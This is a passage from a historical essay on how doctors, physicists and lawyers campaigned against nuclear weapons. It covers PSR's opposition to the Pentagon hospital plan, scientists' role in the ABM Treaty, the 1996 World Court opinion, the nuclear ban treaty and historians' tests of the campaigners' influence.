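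Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) thought the plan was really for nuclear war. The handbook predicted a conflict that would "produce casualties at a higher rate than any other war in history". PSR also counted 112,000 beds the military could already use, so another 50,000 would bring the total above the 153,000 American casualties of the entire Vietnam War. According to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982), Pentagon health official John Beary replied that the plan was for conventional war, which also causes blast injuries and burns, but that it would be "absurd to deny the possibility" of nuclear weapons being used. His colleague John Moxley had said in 1981 that planners had to consider escalation to battlefield nuclear weapons.

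Hospitals in Massachusetts and California responded in different ways, according to Coleman and to Baughman (1981), in *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*.

| Hospital | Response | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of the Valley, Napa | Withdrew, October 1981 | Opposition to the arms race and to treating nuclear war as a rational option |
| Cambridge City Hospital | Declined, November 1981 | Joining might look pro-nuclear; the hospital was small |
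| Sisters of Mercy hospitals, Burlingame | Told by their order not to sign, December 1981 | A conventional war would escalate |
| University of California, five hospitals | Declined, December 1981 | State privacy law; existing emergency programmes |
| Mary's Help, Daly City | Withdrew | Joining would mislead the public about care after a nuclear attack |
| Beth Israel and New England Deaconess, Boston | Declined to join, but unofficially offered 105 and 25 beds | None reported |
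| Brigham and Women's, Boston | Joined with 50 beds | None reported |

Only some of these refusals were acts of medical conscience. The University of California gave legal and practical reasons, and two of the Boston hospitals kept their names off the plan while promising it beds. The Catholic Church played a large part in the California refusals. In October 1981 the archbishop of San Francisco, John Quinn, had urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the plan if it rested on the illusion that doctors could respond effectively to nuclear war.

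The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association both endorsed the plan, so the profession as a whole did not refuse. *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a 1985 social history, describes most American doctors as neutral throughout the nuclear age, with a minority who resisted. Medical organisations had helped the government plan civil defence in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

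By March 1982, 433 hospitals had promised the Pentagon nearly 36,000 beds. In April 1983 the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, announced that the system was in place and called the hospitals' response excellent (Koop (1983), in *Partnership for Preparedness*). According to Lorenzen (1988), in *A Study to Develop a Conceptual Outline*, the scheme had exceeded its goal by 13,323 beds when the department closed it on 1 January 1986. By then the government had built a larger successor, the National Disaster Medical System, for civilian disasters as well as war. Koop had attributed the wider purpose to the danger of a great earthquake in California, not to the doctors' objections. By July 1988 some 1,600 hospitals had promised the new system more than 112,000 beds.

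The refusals failed because the Pentagon could ask other hospitals. The United States had thousands of them, many with empty beds. The campaigners did get a public debate, however. The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the statement by Physicians for Social Responsibility alongside Beary's, and Pentagon officials had to discuss in public how a conventional war might turn nuclear.

Congress's auditors also objected to the plan, on practical grounds. GAO's *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (1979) found basic problems in the study behind the Pentagon's plan. GAO's *The Congress Should Mandate Formation of a Military-VA-Civilian Contingency Hospital System* (1980) argued that the most important issue was how much veterans' hospitals would help. In May 1982 Congress made those hospitals the military's main reserve. The auditors may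 not have caused that decision, but it matched their recommendation much more closely than anything that later happened to the plan matched PSR's.

### Does refusing to prepare abandon the survivors?

The Association of the United States Army, a private group that supports the army, accused PSR of holding soldiers' lives hostage. Its 1982 statement, *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, warned that thousands of wounded might die untreated if the Pentagon had no workable plan. J. Alexander McMahon, president of the American Hospital Association, said he could not understand how refusing to take part would deter a nuclear war. An army doctor, Brigadier General William Winkler, compared soldiers to firemen, who do not choose the fire and cannot start planning on the day it breaks out.

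Witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in May 1982 that in a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc the military could provide emergency surgery for only one in ten of the casualties who needed it. If such a war had stayed conventional, a successful boycott would have meant more deaths among the wounded. The hospitals' case therefore depended on the war turning nuclear. The Sisters of Mercy thought this inevitable, and Coleman concluded that nobody could still believe in a purely conventional war. They might have been right, but medical training gave doctors no special ability to make this judgement about strategy.

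American hospitals could decline to sign a contract, but some British public health doctors had a harder choice because planning for nuclear war was part of their job. Laucht compares them to the government scientists in the Atomic Scientists' Association, who also had two loyalties. The Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons and later the British Medical Association challenged the plans by examining them and publishing their conclusions.

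The British government had already conceded part of their case. In a 1958 booklet, *The Hydrogen Bomb*, it admitted that even an enlarged hospital service could not treat all the injured (quoted in Young, 2018). The Home Office made a similar admission in confidential guidance to the police in the 1980s. In public, officials were more confident. Michael Prophet, a doctor at the health department, told a 1982 meeting at the Royal College of Physicians that planners could not simply assume the worst.

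Prophet had a point, because how much doctors could do depends on the size of the attack. After a single explosion, hospitals outside the damaged area would still be working, and American doctors have since planned for this. *Health Care System Planning for and Response to a Nuclear Detonation* projects more than 1,000 casualties for every available operating room at some hospitals, and calls for training in choosing among patients. Many would die anyway, but good choices would save others, and a doctor who refused to plan for one bomb would be abandoning them. Against hundreds of bombs, the same plan would save few people and might persuade the public that a nuclear war was survivable. Doctors could avoid much of this dilemma by helping with the plans and stating publicly how little the plans would achieve in a large war. This gave up the symbolic force of a refusal but did not require anyone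 to predict how a war would develop.

### The physicists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A government that wants to limit a weapon has to decide what to count, how many to allow and how to detect cheating. Physicists who had designed weapons or advised on them had training in these matters that doctors lacked. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best example of what these physicists could contribute.

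In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to deploy defences against incoming missiles, although his science advisers had told him that the Soviet Union could easily defeat the system and would respond by building more missiles. Johnson was under pressure from Richard Nixon, who claimed that the Soviets were ahead in missile defence.

Two government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, then took the technical argument to the public in *Scientific American*. The defence relied on radar to guide its interceptors. An attacker could release light decoys along with the warheads, and they would travel together above the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow the lighter objects more. The defender would have to work out which objects were warheads or shoot at all of them. The attacker could also confuse or blind the radars. Any country that could build an intercontinental missile could do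 all of this.

The article might have had little effect if the Pentagon had not decided to put the interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and residents feared an accident. Their protests got the attention of Congress, and the physicists gave its members reasons beyond location to doubt the system. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called scientific critics as well as defence officials to testify. Nixon, by then president, moved the interceptors away from the cities, but the Senate approved money for the first two sites only after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Von Hippel concludes that the administration then decided to trade the system away in negotiations with Moscow.

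Soviet leaders also had to change their minds, since they were at first reluctant to limit defensive weapons. In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler treated the American experts as an epistemic community. In his account, they developed the theory of arms control at home, won influence in their own government and passed their ideas to Soviet colleagues. Their central idea, that missile defences feed an arms race, was hard to accept because it meant a country could become safer by leaving itself open to attack.

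Much of the contact took place through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from around the world to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's first secretary general, had left the atomic bomb project in 1944, the only scientist to do so on moral grounds. The project went on without him, much as the Pentagon's hospital plan later went on without Cambridge City Hospital. He probably had more effect through Pugwash than by leaving, because its working groups developed the technical basis for agreements on nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

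Scientists discussed missile defences at Pugwash meetings in the mid-1960s, and in a smaller Soviet-American group organised by Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Shortly before he died in 1972, Millionshchikov drafted a report that credited the ABM Treaty and other agreements to these informal talks. He may have overrated their importance because he had helped to run them, but he also knew the Soviet side from within.

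These scientists discussed particular weapons and policies in detail, and they often had a way to take the details to their governments. IPPNW, founded later, deliberately avoided discussing such specifics.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended by its 1974 protocol, allowed each side one site with 100 interceptors. Each country was on its way to 10,000 long-range warheads, so the interceptors could have stopped only about 1% of them even if every one had worked. Negotiators could also expect each side to check the limit, because launch sites and the large radars that guide interceptors take years to build and are visible to satellites. Doctors could explain why nuclear war had to be prevented, but their training did not equip them to show why 100 interceptors were harmless or how to detect any beyond the limit.

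Underground tests were harder to monitor because an explosion and a small earthquake both shake the ground, and it takes a seismologist to tell them apart. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that an outside group might verify that the tests had stopped. In 1986 American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

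## How did doctors and lawyers take nuclear weapons to courts and treaty talks?

In June 1986, the American law professor Richard Falk gave talks in New Zealand about nuclear weapons and international law. They inspired Harold Evans, a retired magistrate, to start a campaign for the International Court of Justice in The Hague, also known as the World Court, to rule on whether using nuclear weapons was legal. Governments had banned biological weapons in 1972 and were negotiating a ban on chemical ones, but no treaty banned nuclear weapons everywhere. Lawyers disagreed about whether the ordinary laws of war already made it illegal to use them.

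Private citizens cannot put questions to the Court. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask for an advisory opinion on any legal question. UN agencies may also ask, if the Assembly has authorised them and the question falls within their work. Evans needed governments to propose and vote for a resolution, so he wrote a 100-page open letter to the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand. Australia rejected the idea. According to *The World Court Project* (Dewes and Green, 1999), New Zealand was already under pressure from its allies over its nuclear-free law, and in 1989 it decided not to go ahead alone. Kate Dewes and Robert Green helped run the campaign, so their history is detailed but not neutral.

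Evans then looked for support abroad. In May 1992 IPPNW, the International Peace Bureau (a federation of peace groups) and the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA) launched the World Court Project in Geneva. The doctors concentrated on the World Health Organization, and the lawyers on the General Assembly.

### Two requests to the Court

Erich Geiringer, a doctor in Wellington, had suggested the WHO because it was one of the agencies that could ask for an opinion. IPPNW's first attempt, at the World Health Assembly of May 1992, failed because the subject was not on the agenda and few governments were ready. Over the next year IPPNW campaigned in every country where it had members and visited more than 20 diplomatic missions in Geneva. It found 22 governments to sponsor a resolution. Some of their health ministers were IPPNW members.

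Ann Marie Janson, a Swedish doctor, led the lobbying team, which included a former head of New Zealand's health department. Western governments lobbied hard against the resolution, but its sponsors obtained a secret ballot. On 14 May 1993 the assembly adopted it by 73 votes to 40, with 10 abstentions. *The World Court Project* (Dewes and Green, 2002), a later account with the same title, attributes much of the result to the team's standing at the WHO. Many delegates were the lobbyists' friends and colleagues, and the lobbyists were fellow health professionals who did not represent any government.

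The assembly asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. Like the 1962 paper on Boston, it argued that prevention was necessary because treatment would fail, and it added that prevention required clarity about the law.

Opponents had objected that the General Assembly was the proper place for such a question, so the campaigners went there as well. In 1993 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 110 mostly developing countries, introduced a broader resolution that covered threats as well as use, and so put nuclear deterrence in question. Dewes and Green write that the United States, Britain and France sent delegations to many of these countries' capitals and threatened their trade and aid. The group backed down that year but tried again the next. On 15 December 1994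 the General Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

The Court heard both cases together in The Hague from 30 October to 15 November 1995. IPPNW's *30 Years Later* (2026) counts 22 states that spoke, 13 of which argued for illegality. IPPNW and IALANA had drafted model submissions that some governments used for their written arguments. The campaigners also delivered nearly four million signed "declarations of public conscience", most of them from Japan. These relied on the Martens clause, part of the laws of war since 1899. Under it, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even when no treaty covers a case.

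The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the judges large photographs of what the bombs had done. Lijon Eknilang, who came from an atoll in the Marshall Islands that had received fallout from American tests, described her seven miscarriages and babies born without bones. Her personal testimony could not establish how common such births were or how many of them radiation had caused. But lawyers for the nuclear powers argued that the question was political, that "all weapons kill and wound", and that deterrence had saved millions of lives, rather than relying on doubts about the injuries. In the 1950s the physician Albert Schweitzer had predicted that a legal argument would succeed because no government could deny that nuclear weapons violated international law, but several governments now denied it in court.

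### Why the WHO could not ask

The Court ruled on both requests on 8 July 1996. By eleven votes to three, the judges declined to answer the WHO's question. Under the conditions listed in the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, an agency must have authority to request opinions, its question must be a legal one, and the question must arise within the scope of its activities. The WHO met the first two conditions but not the third.

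The judges accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people. But the WHO had asked whether using the weapons was legal, and its work did not depend on the answer, because burn patients need the same treatment either way.

The WHO's supporters argued that prevention was the only effective response to nuclear war and that prevention belongs to public health. In the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its constitutional functions. They added that its 1987 report had declined to outline the political steps that would remove the threat. Supporters cited the WHO's years of work on nuclear war, but the judges found that none of it had dealt with legality. The vote of May 1993 did not help the supporters' case, because a majority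 of member states cannot validate a resolution that goes beyond the organisation's powers.

The judges based this on the principle of speciality. States have general powers, but an international organisation has only the powers its founders gave it and any others it needs to do its job. The UN's founders had given questions of force and disarmament to the UN and public health to the WHO. The judges reasoned that if an agency could rule on any weapon that interfered with its aims, there would be little point in having specialised agencies.

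Sir Douglas Black had said something similar to the doctors at Cambridge in 1982, telling them they had no special mandate to advise politicians on how to avoid a war. The doctors were free to ignore him, but the WHO had to accept the Court's decision. The judges did not question the WHO's medical expertise. They answered the General Assembly the same day, although it had no such expertise, because the UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss peace and disarmament. A request for an advisory opinion, on AI or any other subject, therefore has to come from a body whose mandate covers the question.

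Dewes and Green still consider the WHO request essential. They think that no single government would have risked the anger of the nuclear powers, and that the vote in Geneva showed the non-aligned countries they could win one at the General Assembly in New York. The order of events supports them, though nobody can know whether the General Assembly would have acted without the WHO request.

### The question the Court left open

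The judges voted thirteen to one to answer the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* records their votes on each part of the reply.

| Finding on the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule of international law specifically authorises it | Unanimous |
| No rule bans it completely and universally | 11–3 |
| It is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
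| It must comply with the laws of war | Unanimous |
| It would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but the Court cannot decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith, and conclude, complete nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

The judges found treaties that banned nuclear weapons from particular regions or limited testing and possession, but none that banned their use everywhere. They then turned to the general laws of war, which forbid weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets or that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The judges thought nuclear weapons were "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules. But they also recognised every state's right to survive, and would not ignore that many governments had relied on deterrence for decades.

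Evidence about health affected the first half of that conclusion. The judges said they had to take account of the weapons' capacity to cause untold suffering and to harm future generations, as the survivors and the WHO's reports had described. But this evidence could not settle the exception, because a bomb causes the same injuries when the state that drops it is fighting to survive. The judges would have had to weigh those injuries against the state's survival. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's president, thought it rash to put a state's survival above humanity's. Gilbert Guillaume, the French judge, held that no rule could take away a state's last means of defending itself.

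Ten of the fourteen judges considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful, even though the vote on the disputed paragraph was tied at seven each. Three of the seven who voted against it had also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed, so they opposed the paragraph because it was too weak. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, objected instead that the Court had found that it had no opinion on the most important question about force in modern times.

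According to IPPNW, some campaigners celebrated the Court's general finding and some saw a loophole. Others argued that the threat or use of nuclear weapons couldn't be called unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, because the Court had been unable to decide that question. IPPNW's best evidence that the opinion changed a government's policy is Russia's 2014 military doctrine, which reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that puts the existence of the state in jeopardy. If the Russian government did take that language from the Court, it used the exception for a state's survival rather than the general finding.

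Later attempts to use the opinion in court also had mixed results. In October 1999 a Scottish judge cited it when she told a jury to acquit three women who had damaged equipment for Britain's Trident submarines. Scotland's highest criminal court rejected her reasoning in 2001. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states in The Hague to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Court dismissed the cases against those three in 2016 without deciding whether they had broken the law.

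### From The Hague to a treaty

The Court could only describe existing law, so states that wanted a complete ban would have to write one. In 2005, after a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and former co-president of IPPNW, proposed a campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. He modeled it on the coalition behind the 1997 landmine ban, which governments had negotiated without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. IPPNW adopted the plan in 2006, and in 2007 its Australian affiliate launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne. Tilman Ruff, an Australian public health doctor, was its founding chair.

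ICAN is a coalition of many kinds of organisations, not a campaign group of professionals. It asked governments to support a single policy. IPPNW gave up some of its earlier restraint about policy but gained partners who could lobby where doctors had no special standing.

The medical case also came from a more official body, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has duties under the Geneva Conventions to help victims of war. One of its doctors, Marcel Junod, had reached Hiroshima with medical supplies in September 1945. In April 2010 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, drew on Junod's account in a speech to diplomats in Geneva and warned that no adequate help would be available after another nuclear attack. A month later the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons.

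In November 2011 the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies adopted a joint resolution appealing to governments to ensure that nuclear weapons were never used again, whatever their views on legality, and to negotiate a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate them. The appeal avoided the question that had divided the judges in 1996. A government that believed in the self-defence exception could still accept that relief workers could not cope. In 2013 the societies added a four-year plan to promote the resolution in their own countries.

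Three governments then held conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people.

| Conference | States attending | Main evidence | Host's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | Immediate injuries, damage to health services, capacity for relief | No state or international body could respond adequately |
| Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014 | 146 | Longer-term effects on health, food, climate and the economy | Governments should start work on a binding instrument |
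| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | Radiation, survivors of nuclear tests, risk of accidents | Austria pledged to help fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons |

The Oslo conclusion was more careful than the World Health Assembly's 1993 claim that no health service could significantly help after even one explosion. Relief after a single bomb would be inadequate but not useless, and the Oslo wording allowed for that.

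IPPNW also brought evidence that a nuclear war could harm countries far from the fighting. Ira Helfand, an American emergency physician, used climate and crop models to estimate what would happen if India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. Smoke from the fires would block sunlight and shorten growing seasons, and by the end of 2013 Helfand estimated that two billion people would be at risk of famine. This gave governments in Africa and Latin America a direct interest in other countries' arsenals. But the estimate depends heavily on how much soot the fires would lift into the upper atmosphere, and in 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, calculated much less soot and much milder cooling. The doctors were relying on atmospheric science, in which their medical training gave them no special authority.

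By the time the General Assembly decided in December 2016 to open negotiations, 127 states had endorsed Austria's pledge. Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states did not take part. The treaty bans its members from using nuclear weapons in any circumstances, which closes the gap the judges had left open for those states. It also bans threats, testing and possession. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2017, and the treaty came into force in January 2021.

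Medical evidence appears in two parts of the treaty. In the preamble, the governments recognise that nobody could deal adequately with the consequences of nuclear weapons, and that radiation harms women and girls disproportionately. Article 6 draws on part of this evidence and requires members to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under their jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.

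In September 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026). More than half of the world's states have therefore signed or joined, but the parties include no nuclear-armed state and are well short of the 122 states that voted for the text. IPPNW concedes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026), written for the ruling's thirtieth anniversary, that elimination "seems farther away than ever".

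The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. IPPNW (2026) records that Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW, began her speech there by describing what medicine does when it has no cure. This repeated the argument of 1962, but many of the delegates now had existing patients to discuss as well as a future war. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing, but put off setting up an international trust fund to pay for it.

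### New studies of nuclear war

The WHO had meanwhile stopped working on the subject. It published its last report on nuclear weapons and health in 1993, and its mandate for this work lapsed in 2020 through a routine procedure. IPPNW proposed a new resolution in July 2024, and the Marshall Islands, Samoa and Vanuatu led the effort among governments. Zielinski, Haines and Ruff, who all worked for the resolution, describe in *We need to end nuclear weapons, before they end us* (2025) how they also organised a joint editorial, which 135 medical journals published.

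The World Health Assembly approved the resolution on 26 May 2025. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, counts 84 votes in favour, while Zielinski and colleagues count 86. Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against, and China, India, Israel and Pakistan abstained. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, is on neither list. No NATO member voted in favour. Australia, Japan and South Korea did, although all three rely on American nuclear protection.

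In *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), the World Health Assembly asked the WHO to update its reports of 1983, 1987 and 1993, work with other UN bodies and report on its progress in 2029. This time the assembly asked only about effects, a subject the judges had placed within the WHO's powers in 1996. India (2025) still doubted that the WHO was "the relevant forum" and preferred to leave the matter to disarmament bodies. Because the judges had already settled the legal point in the WHO's favour, this was a political preference.

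Britain's delegate argued that the work would duplicate a UN study when the WHO was short of money, and that no update could change what everyone already knew about the devastation. The cost is a weak objection, because the WHO expected to need only $330,000 over four years. The argument about an update is harder to answer, because doctors have said since 1962 that they could not treat the casualties, and another report is unlikely to change that conclusion. New work could add more on famine, the long-term effects of radiation and how modern health systems would fail. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly listed the 2025 decision among the WHO's mandates in a wider resolution, *Radiation and health* (2026).

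The UN study that Britain had in mind began with a General Assembly resolution in December 2024. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a panel of 21 scientists who will examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades afterwards. The UN last did a broad study of this kind in 1988. The panel covers climate, farming and economics as well as medicine, so it can test the famine estimates in ways a group of doctors could not.

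The members serve as individuals. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists a scientist from Los Alamos and another from the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. It also lists Andrew Haines, who had presented IPPNW's statement to the World Health Assembly two months earlier, and Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and heads IPPNW's branch there.

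The panel first met in September 2025 and chose Tomonaga as a deputy chair. He told reporters that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless governments abandoned deterrence, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). That is a view about strategy, which falls outside the panel's mandate to study the effects of a nuclear war. Governments that dislike the panel's findings may quote him against the panel, but they will find it harder to dismiss any conclusion that the scientists from the weapons institutes also accept. The panel will submit its report to the General Assembly in 2027.

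## Did professional campaigns change nuclear policy?

No nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW, so the treaty is poor evidence of whether a profession can change a nuclear-armed government's policy. Three older cases are a better test. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In August 1985 the Soviet Union began a pause in nuclear testing that lasted more than eighteen months. In December 1987 the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Campaigners have claimed some credit for all three.

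It is hard to know how much credit professional campaigns deserve for changes in nuclear policy. Leaders faced public protest, scientific advice, military costs and a dangerous rival all at once, and these causes affected one another. The historian Lawrence Wittner, as summarised by the Wilson Center, thinks the peace movement grew and shrank in response to nuclear crises. A crisis frightens leaders too, so it can lead to both protests and a treaty even if the protests didn't cause the treaty.

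Campaigners also wrote much of the history. The physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran all took part in the events they describe in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). The main academic case that activists influenced Moscow is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Abrams (2001) called its argument powerful in a review, but Abrams was one of IPPNW's American founders. Official records could correct for this, but many are unavailable. The archives of the Soviet General Staff are still closed, according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Laucht, who studied the British campaigners closely, does not try to gauge their impact, calling that "a problematic task".

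### How to test a claim of influence

Historians who do attempt it ask, in one form or another, four questions about an idea and a decision.

1. Did the idea reach the person who decided?
2. Did it arrive before the decision?
3. Do records from the time show that the decision-maker used it?
4. Would the decision have come anyway?

Campaigners can often answer the first two questions by pointing to a letter or a meeting. The last question is much harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1980s without the doctors. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) offers a partial substitute for that comparison by studying Soviet hardliners, who knew about the country's economic problems but resisted new ideas about security. If ideas were the main cause of the change in Soviet foreign policy, the hardliners should have fought it, whereas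 if economic pressure was the main cause, they should have gone along with it.

### Gorbachev's praise for the doctors

In his 1987 book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev wrote that IPPNW had gained "a tremendous influence on world public opinion" and that "no serious politician has the right to disregard their conclusions". Doctors still quote the passage as a sign that they influenced policy.

Gorbachev's passage about the doctors is weaker evidence that they changed policy than it seems. He credited them with influencing the public, not him, and named no decision he had made because of them. He also had other reasons to praise the doctors, since he wanted foreign readers to support his disarmament proposals, and Yevgeny Chazov, IPPNW's Soviet co-president, became his health minister that same year. The passage does show that Gorbachev knew the doctors' case and wanted to be seen agreeing with it.

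Gorbachev gave a more revealing answer in a 1994 interview (quoted by Zubok in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*), when he was out of office and had less to gain. He told Yuri Smirnov, a Russian scientist, that when he took charge of the nuclear button he already knew the report on "nuclear winter", the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the earth. He also recalled that the reformers he had brought into the leadership had seemed to know the scientists' figures, but some came to him in shock once they had to sign nuclear documents, which suggests that responsibility affected them more than the figures had. Warnings about the consequences of nuclear war had therefore reached the top of the Soviet government, though this one came from climate research.

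Soviet leaders had already concluded that nuclear war was unwinnable when IPPNW's doctors told the public so on Soviet television in 1982. Zubok writes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had agreed on this since the 1970s. Savranskaya and Blanton describe how military planners reached a similar view. Soviet plans for a war in Europe required troops to advance 150 kilometres a day. Studies by a General Staff think-tank in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. The planners could not admit this openly, because party doctrine required them to plan for victory.

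### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Wittner makes the strongest claim for campaigners' influence, writing in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that the disarmament campaign "produced the treaty". In a talk reported by the Wilson Center, he also credited public pressure for President Eisenhower's decision to suspend American nuclear tests in 1958.

The order of events supports him up to a point. In 1957 Linus Pauling and his allies collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists against atmospheric nuclear testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped Soviet tests in 1958, and Eisenhower followed five months later. But the pause ended in 1961. That year Andrei Sakharov told Khrushchev in person that most of the large tests he was planning were unnecessary, but even such direct access made no difference. By Sakharov's account, which von Hippel quotes, Khrushchev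 replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

Khrushchev agreed to the treaty two years later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war. The crisis explains the timing much better than the scientists' arguments, which he had already heard and rejected.

A 1972 Soviet report by Millionshchikov appears to give scientists more credit. He credited the ABM Treaty to informal talks between scientists and listed the test ban among six treaties that he traced to Pugwash proposals. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) reproduces the list, which also includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The list includes so many of the period's major agreements that his claim is hard to accept as stated. Elsewhere in the report he wrote, more carefully, that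 governments had later examined several of the proposals. This is good evidence that Soviet officials heard what scientists discussed at Pugwash, but it is not evidence that Khrushchev signed the test ban because of those discussions.

The terms of the treaty came from a dispute about inspection. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle an underground explosion by a factor of 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. The Soviet government was deeply suspicious of the many on-site inspections that Washington wanted. The two sides settled for banning the tests they could detect from a distance. These were also the tests that spread fallout, so the campaigners won a ban on what they had frightened the public about, but the arms race continued through underground tests.

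Doctors probably had their greatest effect on ratification. When the White House asked Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) for newspaper advertisements in 1963, President Kennedy had already agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty and needed senators to vote for it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds. The advertisements may have helped, but the treaty would almost certainly have passed without them.

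### The Soviet testing moratorium

Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that Soviet nuclear tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* examines how scientists and doctors in both blocs influenced this and other Soviet decisions. Evangelista's earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), concluded that they had "considerable success" on nuclear testing and missile defence.

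There is good evidence that their ideas reached Gorbachev. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who later suggested outside monitoring of the test site, had been exchanging visits with the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control. In December 1984 the party leadership sent him to Britain with Gorbachev, who was not yet the Soviet leader. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev soon afterwards. The Americans did not foresee this. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel says of his Soviet contacts in the interview *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021).

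Velikhov's position does not prove that he or his American friends gave Gorbachev the idea. Khrushchev had stopped tests in the same way in 1958, so Gorbachev could have been following a Soviet precedent. The doctors' best-known meeting with Gorbachev, when he received Lown and Chazov in the Kremlin in December 1985, came four months after the moratorium began, so it could at most have affected the moratorium's extension.

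American officials suspected propaganda when Gorbachev extended the nuclear test moratorium in August 1986. FBIS (1986), the US agency that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he was playing mainly to critics of President Reagan in Western Europe and the United States. He did face some resistance at home. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported that the Politburo went ahead despite what Gorbachev called "the tone of alarm" in letters from Soviet citizens, who feared for their security. If FBIS was right, the campaigners still mattered, because Gorbachev had something to gain from a moratorium only if many people in the West wanted one. The campaigners' influence would then have come from the number of people who wanted a moratorium rather than from the quality of the argument for it.

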